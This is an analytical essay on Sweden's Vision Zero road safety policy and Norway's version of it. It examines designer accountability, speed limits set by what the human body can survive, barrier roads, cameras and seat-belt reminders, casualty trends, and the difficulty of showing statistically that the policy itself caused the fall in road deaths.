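The drunk driver may go to prison if he or she survives, while the official who postponed the barrier will probably face no serious penalty. In *Road Safety as a Shared Responsibility and a Public Problem*, McAndrews (2013) argues that Vision Zero needs institutions that hold experts accountable, because a code of ethics relies on experts to regulate themselves and gives nobody else a way to enforce it.

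In a 2005 study, Van der Burg and Van Gorp asked engineers who designed trailers about their moral responsibilities. The engineers thought they had to obey traffic law and make a strong, economical product, but they did not seem to think they should look for ways to make traffic safer than the law required. Such engineers are system designers by Sweden's definition, but a statement by parliament that they are ultimately responsible is unlikely to change their designs if their company's customers want cheap trailers.

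Tingvall now seems to agree that ethics may not be enough. In 2022, after decades of relying on persuasion, he suggested that "maybe" Sweden needs "duty of care" legislation to protect citizens from poor design and operation. Employers already have such a duty. If a forklift hits someone in a warehouse, the driver may have made a mistake, but under the law it also matters whether the employer had made the workplace safe.

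Legal duties can also discourage designers from fixing hazards. On the E4, leaving out the concrete foundation would already have looked like an admission of guilt. If a court could also have used that as evidence against the agency, the agency's lawyers would have had a stronger reason to put the foundation back.

Lawmakers could reduce that problem by making it the authority's duty to investigate after a death, publish what it found and either act or explain why not. A court or inspectorate could penalise it for skipping those steps. The 2000 inquiry made a related proposal, that designers study fatal crashes.

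It's harder to say how much the authority would have to spend. A duty to take every "necessary" measure would be as unaffordable as the strong reading of Vision Zero, but if the duty covered only reasonable measures, a court would have to decide whether SEK 120 million is a reasonable amount to spend to save two lives. Tingvall wants to get rid of such trade-offs in road safety, but a duty of care that courts could enforce would probably bring them back.

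Nobody has shown that a general duty would save lives, and Sweden's partial law doesn't provide a clean test. Researchers could compare deaths on the trans-European network with deaths on other roads after 2010. But the state has other good reasons to improve its busiest roads first, so they couldn't easily separate the effect of the law from that of spending on those roads. The case for accountability therefore rests mostly on fairness and the example of workplaces. Both are good reasons to try it, preferably starting with the duty to investigate.

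### Whether drivers become careless

Other critics think designers already have too much responsibility. Ekelund, the Swedish critic who called the policy paternalistic, argued in 1999 that laws such as a bicycle helmet requirement lead people to believe that the authorities have studied the risks and decided for them. People may then assume that anything the law allows is safe, stop informing themselves and behave more carelessly.

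Ekelund offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to believe as a claim about life in general. Cyclists who have to wear a helmet still know that thin ice is dangerous. The claim is more plausible within traffic, where people might drive faster or pay less attention because they feel protected.

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist took up that narrower possibility in 2012. They pointed to aviation, where pilots who were used to safety devices had become inattentive, and thought the same could happen to drivers whose cars have systems that work throughout the journey, such as collision avoidance. A driver who trusts the car to brake may stop watching the road. But an alcohol interlock doesn't help once the car is moving, so it gives sober drivers no new reason to relax.

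By this reasoning, whether drivers become careless depends on the particular device rather than on the policy's view of responsibility. Few drivers know what the Riksdag decided about system designers, and those who do can still be prosecuted for reckless driving. The policy's creators also asked more of road users than the law did. Tingvall wrote in 1997 that road users are morally responsible for the health of everyone else on the road, including in situations that no rule foresees, and that they should make clear and powerful demands on the designers.

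A safety measure can also save lives even if it makes drivers somewhat less careful. If a barrier makes a car that drifts out of its lane 80% less likely to kill someone, drivers would have to drift five times as often to cancel the benefit. Engineers can check whether the benefit is being lost by counting deaths and serious injuries after they build the barrier, instead of assuming that drivers will behave as before.

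They should also check who gets hurt. A driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes and airbags keeps some of the added protection, but a pedestrian gets no help from the airbags and faces a faster car. Total deaths could fall while the danger to pedestrians increased. This is the most serious form of the carelessness objection, because the driver's false confidence endangers the people with the least protection.

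## Designing roads and cars around what the body can survive

Engineers who follow Vision Zero work out which crashes could happen and try to keep each one within human tolerance, the mechanical force that a body can take without death or lasting injury. In the wording of Tingvall and Haworth, "no foreseeable accident should be more severe than the tolerance of the human". The same rule applies on motorways and on streets where people and cars mix, so those streets have to be safe for pedestrians, who have no protection in a crash.

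Engineers can check in advance whether people could survive the crashes a road allows, while an authority that relies on crash records has to wait for injuries. If one car can hit the side of another at 80 km/h at a junction, the junction fails, even if nobody has been hurt there yet.

### Force as a dose

Tingvall and Haworth treat force like a dose of poison, with injury as the response. Belin and colleagues had already drawn this idea as two curves in 1997. One shows how many crashes happen at each level of force, with many minor crashes and few severe ones. The other shows the risk of lasting injury, which stays near zero for mild crashes and then climbs steeply. Multiplying the two curves at each level and adding up the results gives the number of people seriously hurt.

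Here is an invented example, with one person at risk in each crash.

| Violence of the crash | Risk of serious injury | Crashes before redesign | Crashes after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 800 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 10% | 150 | 200 |
| High | 60% | 50 | 0 |
| **All crashes** | | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| **Serious injuries** | | 53 | 30 |

The redesigned roads have 200 more crashes and 23 fewer serious injuries. A campaign that prevented one in ten crashes at every level of impact severity would have left about 48 serious injuries.

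Speed matters so much because a car's kinetic energy (½mv²) rises with the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car carries about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h, so increasing its speed by two-thirds gives it 2.8 times as much energy.

The people in the car have to lose their share of that energy too, and the force on them depends on the distance over which they stop. Someone who goes from 50 km/h to a standstill over one metre, as the car's front crumples and the belt stretches, feels an average of about 10 times the force of gravity. Someone without a belt who stops within 10 centimetres against the dashboard feels about 100 times the force of gravity. Carmakers can therefore raise the speed at which people survive, but mainly for those wearing belts in frontal crashes.

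A pedestrian gets very little of that distance. As the British charity Road Safety Foundation explains in *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), the car is so much heavier that it barely slows, while the pedestrian almost instantly reaches the car's speed. A car that hits a lorry is in a similar position, because the car takes nearly all of the change in speed.

### Four speeds from 1999

Tingvall and Haworth turned this into a short table of long-term maximum travel speeds, assuming that everyone wears a seat belt and every car is as well designed as the best ones.

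| Place | Crash that the speed has to allow for | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cars can meet | A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Junction | A car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Road with nothing between the lanes | Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Road where neither a side nor a head-on collision can happen | A car hits a barrier or something else beside the road | 100 km/h or more |

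The survivable speed is lower for side impacts than for head-on ones because a car has a long front to crumple but only a door at the side. An authority that wants faster traffic has to prevent the type of crash that sets the limit, for example by building a footbridge or a barrier between opposing lanes.

These numbers did not come from experiments. Tingvall and six co-authors later wrote that no data existed in 1999 to validate the table, and they described its assumptions as aspirations (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*). The table also treats travel speed and impact speed as the same, which is pessimistic because many drivers brake before impact.

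### The table against later injury data

Researchers now usually call a speed safe if no more than 10% of collisions at that speed cause death or a serious injury. A serious injury is one rated at least 3 on a six-point severity scale. They use 10% because their data include too few serious injuries at low speeds to estimate smaller risks well. The threshold is far above zero, and the scale doesn't measure lasting harm. The Road Safety Foundation notes that a neck injury rated 1 can trouble someone for years.

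The evidence suggests that most pedestrians struck at 30 km/h survive. In *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) combined 20 studies from six countries and found that the odds of death rise by 11% for every extra km/h. The risk of death is 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. On the same curve, it is a little under 30% at 50 km/h.

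Those estimates are probably too high, because crash investigators tend to collect the worst cases. If 15% of the pedestrians in a sample died when the national figure is 10%, the curve will exaggerate the danger. Only five of the 20 studies corrected for this bias. Early studies put the risk of death at 60 km/h at 80% to 90%, while a later review that allowed for the bias put it at about 20%.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, did make the correction. They studied 202 recent crashes and weighted them to match national figures. The risk of death reached 10% only at 50 km/h, but the risk of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h. For an average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample, their formulas give these risks (slightly lower for death than their published curve):

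| Impact speed | Death | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | About 1% | About 16% |
| 50 km/h | About 8% | About 55% |

A 30 km/h limit is much better at preventing deaths than serious injuries, and Vision Zero aims to prevent both. Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, concludes from German crash data that the limit should be 25 km/h where cars and pedestrians meet.

The risk also depends on the pedestrian and the vehicle. Kröyer (2015), in *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?*, measured traffic speeds at places in Sweden where cars had hit pedestrians, and found that both speed and the pedestrian's age were related to how badly people were hurt. Monfort and Mueller found that the height of the vehicle's front matters a great deal at higher speeds. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 52% for a car of typical height and 90% for a typical pickup. At 24 km/h, the risks differed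 by little more than a percentage point, which is another argument for low speeds in a country with many pickups.

The table's figure of 70 km/h for head-on crashes was optimistic in 1999. Rizzi and colleagues cite American crash data in which the risk of serious injury was 10% when each car was travelling at 53 km/h and 50% at 76 km/h, which puts the risk at 70 km/h at more than one in three. But the Road Safety Foundation describes a 2024 study of German crashes that found a 10% risk at 70 to 75 km/h for belted people in cars with good safety ratings, so the table's figure may now be realistic for the best cars.

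The proposals that experts have made since then differ widely.

| Highest speed, km/h | Car and pedestrian | Side impact | Head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Autoliv | 25 | – | 55 |
| Road Safety Foundation, for British roads | 32, or 16 near schools and hospitals | 48, or 32 with lorries | 48, or 32 with lorries |
| Rizzi and colleagues, for cars built in 2030 | 40 with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 | 60, or 40 with lorries | 80, or 50 with lorries |

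The last row is the consensus of seven experts, two of whom worked for companies that make safety equipment. They reached 80 km/h by reasoning that two good cars of 2030 could collide head-on at 60 km/h each without serious injuries, and that automatic braking would take off 20 km/h before the impact.

According to *Revisiting What Sweden Means by Vision Zero* (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024), Sweden already allows 80 km/h on roads without a barrier, and more where there is little traffic. But Rizzi and colleagues don't expect the oldest cars on Swedish roads to meet the 2030 standard until about 2050, and their 80 km/h figure doesn't cover collisions with lorries. So today's limit is too high by the policy's own rule.

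### Thirteen metres

Speed also affects whether the car hits anyone. Suppose a child runs into the road 13.5 metres ahead of a car. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate.

| | 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
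| Distance covered before braking | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 5.0 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 13.3 m | 27.7 m |

The driver travelling at 30 km/h stops just short of the child. At 50 km/h, even a driver who is just as alert and brakes just as hard reaches the child before the brakes begin to work. The car hits at full speed, with 2.8 times the energy the slower car had before braking.

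In this example, lowering the limit prevents the crash altogether. An injury curve covers only people who have been hit, so a table based on survivable impacts understates how much a lower speed protects pedestrians.

### Barriers between lanes

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 km of two-lane roads that were 13 metres wide, with room for drivers to overtake into oncoming traffic. They made up 14% of the main road network by length, but almost 100 people died on them every year, about a quarter of all deaths on national roads (Carlsson 2009, *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers*).

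From 1998 the Road Administration turned many of them into "2+1" roads, which have three lanes and a barrier, usually of steel cable. The middle lane alternates between directions, so drivers can still overtake every few kilometres. A driver who drifts across the road hits a flexible cable instead of an oncoming car. The old roads were already wide enough, so converting them was cheap compared with building a motorway. VTI puts the usual cost of conversion at £325,000 to £500,000 per kilometre.

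Roger Johansson said that these roads cut deaths by about 80%. The evaluation found a fall of 77%, according to a summary by the VTI researcher Anna Vadeby (Vadeby, *Results – Safety Benefits of Implemented Measures*). Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63% on roads with a 90 km/h limit and by 51% on those with a 110 km/h limit. The number of crashes that injured anyone hardly changed, and drivers hit the cable rather often. Slower traffic can't explain the result, because average speeds rose by about 2 km/h on the 90 km/h roads.

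A planner who counted only injury crashes would have written off one of the most successful measures in Swedish road safety.

Figures like these can overstate a measure's effect, because authorities tend to rebuild a road after an unusually bad few years, and deaths there would probably have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Elvik et al. (2017), in *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects*, studied a Norwegian two-lane road that the authorities had rebuilt as a divided motorway. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell from 71 to 11, or by 85%. After correcting for regression to the mean and for the general improvement in road safety, they attributed a fall of 75% to the new road.

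Sweden later tried the same idea on roads that had been only nine metres wide, after widening them slightly. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 63% between junctions but by only 50% when junctions were included, because a barrier can't protect people turning across traffic. Vadeby cautions that these figures come from little data and a short follow-up.

VTI reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury fell by 40% to 50% on 2+1 roads, even though they might seem the most vulnerable to the steel cable. This is presumably because hitting an oncoming car is even more dangerous than hitting the cable.

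Cars also run off the outer side of the road. Belin and colleagues point out that drivers do this for many reasons, including ice, sleep, a phone and a wasp, but get hurt in only a few ways, such as by hitting a tree or rolling over. It is easier to deal with the trees than with everything that makes drivers leave the road. Rizzi and colleagues cite research that found flexible roadside barriers prevent about 90% of serious injuries in run-off crashes on fast rural roads.

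### Roundabouts, limits and cameras

At an ordinary crossroads, a driver who misses a stop sign can hit the side of another car at the road's full speed. A roundabout makes everyone slow down and turn, so cars meet at a shallow angle. Slowing from 70 to 30 km/h removes 82% of a car's kinetic energy. Drivers may well have more minor crashes as they merge, but Vision Zero accepts these.

It is less clear how much roundabouts help pedestrians. In *How to reduce pedestrian fatalities*, Stigson, Klingegård and Kullgren (2023) used the Transport Administration's files on 226 pedestrians killed in Sweden between 2011 and 2016 to assess what could have prevented each death. They judged that roundabouts would have saved 15 of them and that crossings built to keep cars below 30 km/h would have saved 81.

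Changes to speed limits come closer to an experiment, because Sweden lowered many and raised some when it began matching rural limits to each road's safety in 2008. Vadeby reports 17 fewer deaths a year overall, 14 of them on roads where the limit went from 90 to 80 km/h. Serious injuries fell by 16 a year on 2+1 roads where the limit dropped from 110 to 100 km/h, and rose by 15 a year on motorways where it went from 110 to 120 km/h. Raising the motorway limit is hard to reconcile with a rule against trading health for travel time.

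Sweden marks every speed camera with a sign because the cameras are meant to slow drivers down rather than catch them. On roads with cameras, average speeds fell by 4.3%, the share of drivers over the limit fell by 35%, and deaths fell by 30%.

A 30% drop in deaths is surprisingly large for a 4.3% drop in average speed. By a rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, deaths vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so the slowdown should prevent about 16% of them. The drop was larger partly because the fastest drivers, who are the most dangerous, slowed down most. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since the cameras went up on especially hazardous roads. The true effect could well be smaller than 30%, but it is probably at least 16%.

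### Belts and breath tests

In the mid-1990s only about 40% of car occupants killed in Sweden were wearing a seat belt, although most Swedes wore one. More campaigns seemed pointless, because most people who didn't buckle up already thought seat belts were a good idea. Researchers, insurers and carmakers instead worked out what a good seat-belt reminder should do, and Euro NCAP added reminders to its tests.

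The seat-belt reminder makes a noise but leaves the choice to the driver. Eveby and Håkansson cite a 2008 study that found 97.5% of people wore seat belts in cars with a reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without one. The reminder may not explain the whole difference, because cars with reminders were newer and their owners may already have been more careful.

The evidence for alcohol interlocks is weaker. Swedish companies fit them to show that their drivers are sober, and people suspected of drunk driving can apply to use one instead of losing their licence. Stigson and colleagues estimated that interlocks would have prevented nine of the 226 pedestrian deaths, or 4%. Their estimate is a judgement based on case files, whereas the figures for barriers and cameras come from counting casualties on real roads. It also leaves out people who die in the drunk driver's car or in a car it hits.

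### How likely a crash is

The specification's definition of a safe road does not include the probability of a crash. A crash that engineers expect once in a century therefore counts the same as one they expect every month, and the quiet road with two expected deaths in sixty years fails the test just as the busy one does.

But planners can't use a definition of the finished road to decide which road to rebuild first. Tingvall and Haworth suggest using traffic volume to judge how important each change is, and Sweden lets lightly used roads keep higher limits. The curves that Belin and colleagues drew also include probability from the start, because one of them counts crashes. Belin and colleagues state outright that designers need to prevent crashes as well as injuries, and the lower speed in the example with the child does both.

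The critics are right that Belin and colleagues wanted to move the main effort from preventing crashes to preventing injuries. This made sense in 1997, when the usual way to prevent a crash was to ask drivers to be careful, but it makes less sense once cars can brake by themselves. Stigson and colleagues found that automatic braking for pedestrians had more potential than any other measure they considered, and thought it could have prevented 131 of the 226 deaths.

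That estimate assumes much better sensors than cars had at the time. Existing systems reduced collisions with pedestrians by only 20% to 25%, and had no effect in the dark. Swedish cars also last about 18 years, so even good technology takes decades to reach every car. Stigson and colleagues didn't expect the full benefit before 2050, whereas a town can build a raised crossing within months.

Engineers at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, object to slowing everyone down in the meantime, because going from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey about two-thirds longer (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018, *Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?*). They propose that a car brake gently whenever it gets too close to the car in front to stop in time if that car brakes hard. They prove that a car following this rule won't run into the one in front,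 provided that its sensors work and the other car doesn't brake harder than the rule assumes. They think this would prevent about 99% of rear-end crashes, but that number depends on their estimate of how often the sensors fail. The rule also doesn't protect a child who runs out from behind a van, because it only responds to the distance to the car in front.

### Driverless cars

Mobileye first devised its rule for self-driving cars. Such a car is a vehicle measure like the belt reminder, but far more ambitious. It replaces the human driver, who may drink, text or fall asleep, and whose mistakes the rest of the system has to absorb.

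Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the most experience. Its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are, according to the company's own comparisons.

Those results depend on what the company counts as comparable human driving. Their meaning for Vision Zero is also unclear, because an injury crash can involve anything from a bruise to a death, and the 2+1 roads show that injury crashes and deaths can change by very different amounts. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to cover several hundred million miles to show whether it kills fewer people.

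Waymo's cars have also driven mostly on city streets, in places the company chose, so it is hard to predict from their record how driverless cars would do on a Swedish country road in January, where the deadliest crashes are head-on.

Driverless cars still need distance to stop. Rizzi and colleagues assume that a car of 2030 will take half a second to detect a danger and brake fully. If such a car is doing 50 km/h when the child runs out 13.5 metres ahead, it brakes for the last six and a half metres and hits the child at about 36 km/h. It could stop in time only if it were doing about 38 km/h or less. If the child comes out from between parked cars, the distance may be only two or three metres, so Rizzi and colleagues want even these cars to pass at walking pace.

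## Results in Sweden and Norway

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, the year the Riksdag adopted Vision Zero, and 203 in 2025. No year since the end of the Second World War had fewer road deaths, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The figures below for 1990 and for 2000 to 2020 come from *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021), the International Transport Forum's profile of Sweden.

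| Year | Deaths | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Per billion vehicle-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 772 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 541 | 6.1 | – |
| 2000 | 591 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 2010 | 266 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 324 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2019 | 221 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 204 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 213 | 2.0 | – |
| 2025 | 203 | 1.9 | – |

Road deaths in Sweden fell by 62% between 1997 and 2025. They rose during the policy's first three years, more than halved in the next ten, and then stayed roughly level for most of a decade. Traffic grew by 21% between 2000 and 2019, so the risk per kilometre fell faster than the number of deaths. The number of people under 18 killed on Swedish roads fell from 69 in 1990 to nine in 2025.

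Agencies publish slightly different numbers for the same year. In April 2026 Trafikanalys put Sweden's road deaths in 2025 at 208 in its yearly review of the country's transport goals, which used preliminary figures, and at 203 in the official statistics twelve days later. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths fell from 210 to 208 according to the review, but by ten according to the official statistics.

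Suicides make a bigger difference. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) lists 21 suicides in 2024, fewer than usual, separately from that year's 213 deaths. The 1997 figure probably includes some suicides, because statisticians hadn't yet begun to exclude them. Adding 21 to the 2025 figure would reduce the fall since 1997 from 62% to 59%. The change in counting also makes the drop to 266 in 2010 look steeper than it was.

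### Three interim targets

Sweden has missed one of its interim targets for deaths and met one, and will probably miss the current one.

| Target year | Most deaths allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 270 | About 440, missed |
| 2020 | 220 | 204, met |
| 2030 | 133 | 203 in 2025, unlikely to be met |

The Riksdag used the 2007 level of 440 road deaths as the base for its next target. Deaths had fallen by less than a fifth between 1996 and 2007.

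Sweden met the 2020 target with some luck. Traffic fell by 7% that year because of the pandemic, while deaths per kilometre hardly changed. At the same risk per kilometre, 2019 traffic levels would have led to about 220 deaths, which was the limit. It also helped that suicides were counted in the base year but not in 2020. Adding a normal year's suicides to the 204 deaths would have put Sweden over the limit. Sweden was never close to meeting the European Union's stricter target of 133.

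To meet its target of 133 road deaths in 2030, Sweden has to reduce deaths by about 8% a year from their 2025 level. Since 2010 they have fallen by less than 2% a year. Trafikanalys judges that recent progress has been too slow for Sweden to be likely to meet the target. The target is half the average for 2017 to 2019, and the 324 deaths in 2018 raised that average, which made the target easier to meet. The European Union's target for 2030 corresponds to at most 110 deaths in Sweden.

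Serious injuries are further off course. Trafikverket estimates that 4,600 people suffered lasting harm in 2024, more than the year before, against a limit of 2,800 in 2030. Injured cyclists account for much of the increase since 2021, and electric scooter injuries have also grown. Trafikverket thinks a new law on Sweden's accident database probably contributed, so some of the increase may come from better records. The estimate excludes pedestrian falls that don't involve a vehicle, which are the most common cause of serious injury in the road environment and have a separate target.

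### Why progress slowed after 2010

Most of the lives saved since 2010 belonged to people in cars.

| Road users killed | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 151 | 99 |
| Motorcyclists | 37 | 28 |
| Pedestrians | 31 | 27 |
| Cyclists | 21 | 25 |
| Others | 26 | 24 |
| **Total** | 266 | 203 |

Deaths among car occupants fell by 52, out of a total fall of 63. Trafikverket credits safer cars and better roads, which protect people inside cars much more than people outside them. Deaths among all other road users fell by only about a tenth in fifteen years.

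Sweden also made little progress on two things its planners consider essential. One is compliance with speed limits. The goal for 2020 was for 80% of traffic on state roads to keep to the limit, but only 49% did, about the same as when measurements began in 1996. The share had risen to 54% by 2024, and the 80% goal now applies to 2030. According to ITF, the number of speeding fines that police officers issued fell sharply between 2011 and 2016, and the police also did fewer breath tests.

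The other is separating opposing lanes. On national roads with limits of 90 km/h or more, 85% of traffic had a barrier between the lanes in 2020. Hurtig and colleagues give 86% for 2022 and say Sweden needs 96% by 2030, but Trafikverket's figure for 2024 was 85% again. Sweden had presumably started with the roads that were busiest and cheapest to rebuild. In 2025 people died most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h, which these figures don't cover.

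Some of the remaining deaths are hard to prevent through road design. About 98% of Swedish drivers wear a seat belt, yet 30% of the car drivers killed in 2024 were not wearing one. Crashes involving alcohol or drugs killed 53 people in each of 2019 and 2020.

A supporter could defend Vision Zero to some extent by saying that Sweden's progress slowed because the country stopped applying it properly. The government partly agreed, since it relaunched the policy in 2016 in response to the stagnation. But nearly half of traffic still breaks the speed limit, and this counts against the policy as Sweden has practised it, because Vision Zero gives designers the ultimate responsibility when drivers ignore the rules.

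### What would have happened anyway

Swedish road deaths peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966 and had been falling for thirty years when the Riksdag voted for Vision Zero. One way to judge the policy is to extend that earlier decline to 2025 and compare the projected number of deaths with the 203 that occurred.

Whether Vision Zero appears to have sped up the fall in Sweden's road deaths depends almost entirely on which earlier years are used for comparison. From 1965 to 1997, deaths fell by an average of 2.7% a year. At that rate Sweden would have had about 249 deaths in 2025, more than it actually had, so the policy looks like a modest success. But deaths fell by 5% a year from 1990 to 1997, and the policy looks like a failure if that rate is used, since it would have led to about 130 deaths. Neither rate is a good guide, because the policy's creators attribute the fall in the early 1990s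 mostly to the economy, and there is no particular reason why a trend should continue for 28 years.

Other countries provide a better comparison. Elvik (2018) notes in *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?* that road deaths have fallen by about 80% since around 1970 in many countries with a lot of cars. Sweden's had fallen by 80% from their peak by 2010, so its long-run record is fairly ordinary for a rich country.

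Britain is a useful comparison because its roads were also among the safest in the world in 1997, and it had no national goal of zero deaths in the following years.

| | 1997 | 2010 | 2019 | Change, 1997–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 541 | 266 | 221 | −59% |
| Britain | 3,599 | 1,850 | 1,752 | −51% |

Until 2010 Sweden and Britain improved almost equally, by 51% and 49%. Sweden did better after that, but progress slowed in both countries, which suggests that they shared some of the causes. One may be the financial crisis, which may have made 2010 an unusually safe year. Deaths tend to fall in a recession and rise again as the economy recovers.

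The comparison with Britain may hide part of Vision Zero's effect, because the policy may have saved lives in Britain too. Swedes and Britons buy many of the same cars, and Swedish researchers and officials helped to make those cars safer, for example through the crash-test programme Euro NCAP. British engineers also built roundabouts and put up speed cameras without a goal of zero. The comparison can therefore test, at most, whether having the goal made a large difference in Sweden, and there is little sign of one before 2010.

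To estimate the policy's effect properly, researchers would need to work out how many people would have died in Sweden without it. They could look for a weighted mix of other countries whose deaths closely followed Sweden's before 1997, then check whether Sweden had fewer deaths than the mix afterwards. No such study seems to exist. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025), in *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, reviewed 106 studies of Vision Zero and similar policies and found only seven on results or potential results. By their description, none of the seven estimates Swedish deaths without the policy. One cites the steady fall in deaths after 1997, but deaths were already falling before then, and the later fall could as easily be a continuation of that trend.

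### Norway after 2001

Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001 with the support of every party in its parliament, and its figures look more favourable to the policy. Road deaths fell by 2.1% a year between 1970 and 2000. From 2000 to 2019 they fell by about 6% a year, although traffic grew by 42%, according to ITF's *Norway road safety*. As of 2025, Norway had recorded the fewest road deaths per inhabitant in Europe for nine years running.

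The decline sped up after Norway adopted the policy, which didn't clearly happen in Sweden. But this is less impressive than it looks. Norway had 341 deaths in 2000, well above its 1990s average of 306, so some improvement was likely anyway. The faster decline also roughly coincided with the large fall in Sweden, when electronic stability control and better crash protection were spreading through cars in both countries.

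Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, tried to work out what caused the decline. According to their fitted trend lines, deaths fell by 68.6% over the period and serious injuries by 50.5%. They analysed the combined number of people killed or seriously injured, which fell by 54.1%. Their breakdown of causes is mainly about injuries, because far more people are seriously injured than killed.

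For each factor, they estimated how many people would have been killed or seriously injured without it. For 2010, for example, the trend line gives 982 people, and they estimated that the number would have been 1,059 without the safety improvements made to roads since 2000. The improvements had therefore reduced the total by about 7% (982 / 1,059 = 0.927).

Combining the factors is harder because their effects overlap. For example, a barrier and a lower speed could each save the same driver from dying in a head-on crash. Suppose three factors leave 90%, 80% and 70% of casualties when each acts alone. If they work independently, the combined reduction is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 49.6%. Elvik and Høye also used two more cautious formulas, which assume that the strongest factors reduce the effect of the others. In the same example, these give 38.1% and 31.9%. Elvik and Høye based their main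 breakdown on the formula that gives 38.1% here.

Two researchers at TØI, the Norwegian transport institute, found that the factors they could measure explain 59% of the fall in deaths and serious injuries. TØI gives a range of 54% to 64%. Slower traffic contributed most, followed by road improvements and then safer cars, but no single factor dominated. Greater use of seat belts, speed cameras and bicycle helmets also helped.

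Elvik and Høye had too little data on several other possible causes, including work on municipal roads, 30 km/h zones, changes in drunk driving and better emergency care, so they think they have probably underestimated the contribution of safety measures. Some of the fall may also be due to less complete recording, because Norwegian police seem to have recorded a smaller share of serious injuries in 2019 than in 1991. Elvik and Høye describe their estimates as "educated guesses, at best".

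Even a perfect breakdown would not show whether the changes that saved lives, such as slower traffic, would have happened without Vision Zero. The connection is fairly direct in some cases, such as speed limits, which Norway reviewed after adopting the policy and lowered in 2001 on more than 1,100 kilometres of dangerous road. It is much weaker for safer cars, which Norway imports and would have bought anyway.

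*Risk of road traffic injury in Norway 1970–2022* (Elvik, 2024) reports that insurance data since 1992 show no decline in the risk of having an accident that leads to a claim. Norwegians apparently crash about as often per kilometre as they did thirty years ago, and get hurt less. Vision Zero's designers wanted this result, but better cars and better hospitals would produce the same pattern in a country without the policy.

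### Testing the policy statistically

*Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach* (Elvik and Nævestad, 2023) is the most direct attempt to test the approach as a whole. Safe System is the international name for managing roads on the assumption that people make mistakes. Elvik was an early critic of Vision Zero, which makes him an unlikely advocate for it.

They gave the main elements of the approach simple definitions that they could measure, so that each became a variable with a value for every year. They then used negative binomial regression to relate these variables to the number of people killed or seriously injured in Norway. This type of model is meant for counts that vary more than pure chance would make them. It can be written as

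ln(expected casualties) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is one of the variables and each b shows how casualties change with it when the others stay the same. If b is −0.02, for example, casualties are about 2% lower for each one-unit increase in x.

Elvik and Nævestad also worked out what pattern of results to expect if the approach is effective, and their findings broadly matched it. They say the models don't support a causal interpretation, but that such an interpretation would become plausible if researchers found the same pattern in other data.

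They are right to be cautious. Suppose the share of traffic on roads with barriers and the share of cars with stability control both rise by two percentage points every year, while casualties fall. The regression can't separate their effects, because neither share ever changes without the other. Norway's history contains many such trends, and we can't compare it with a Norway that never adopted Vision Zero.

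Yet Elvik and Nævestad conclude that the approach has "highly likely" led to a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had. Their regression alone can't justify this causal claim, but the claim is reasonable given the evidence that barriers and lower speeds save lives and the fact that Norway used more of both after 2001. That evidence doesn't show how much larger the improvement was, and the regression doesn't give a trustworthy estimate.

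*The development of a road safety policy index and its application* (2024), a later attempt, has the same difficulty. It combines ten Norwegian safety measures into a single index, which rises from 50 in 1980 to 185 in 2021. Anything else that improved over those four decades will tend to match the fall in deaths about as well as the index does.

Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy*, looked instead at the road safety plans that Norway has produced every four years since 2002. They scored each plan on such things as whether it had a numerical target, analysed the problems and made someone responsible for each measure. The scores rose from 19.9 for the first plan to 45.0 for the one covering 2018 to 2021. Casualties tended to fall faster under plans with higher scores.

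This is very weak evidence because it covers only five plans and one earlier period, and Elvik and colleagues say that it doesn't show causation. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, but they rejected it because it implied that a good enough plan would increase the number of casualties. They were probably right, but the data can't support much of a conclusion if choosing the curve instead could reverse it.

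Their count of the measures in each plan is more informative. The plans listed between 95 and 239 measures each, and research had shown that only 3% to 15% of them reduce deaths or serious injuries. The share was 14.7% in the first plan and 5.1% in the latest one they studied. The other measures may work, and some are hard to evaluate. But Norway's planners evidently filled much of their programme with measures nobody had shown to save lives, even though the policy is supposed to rest on science.

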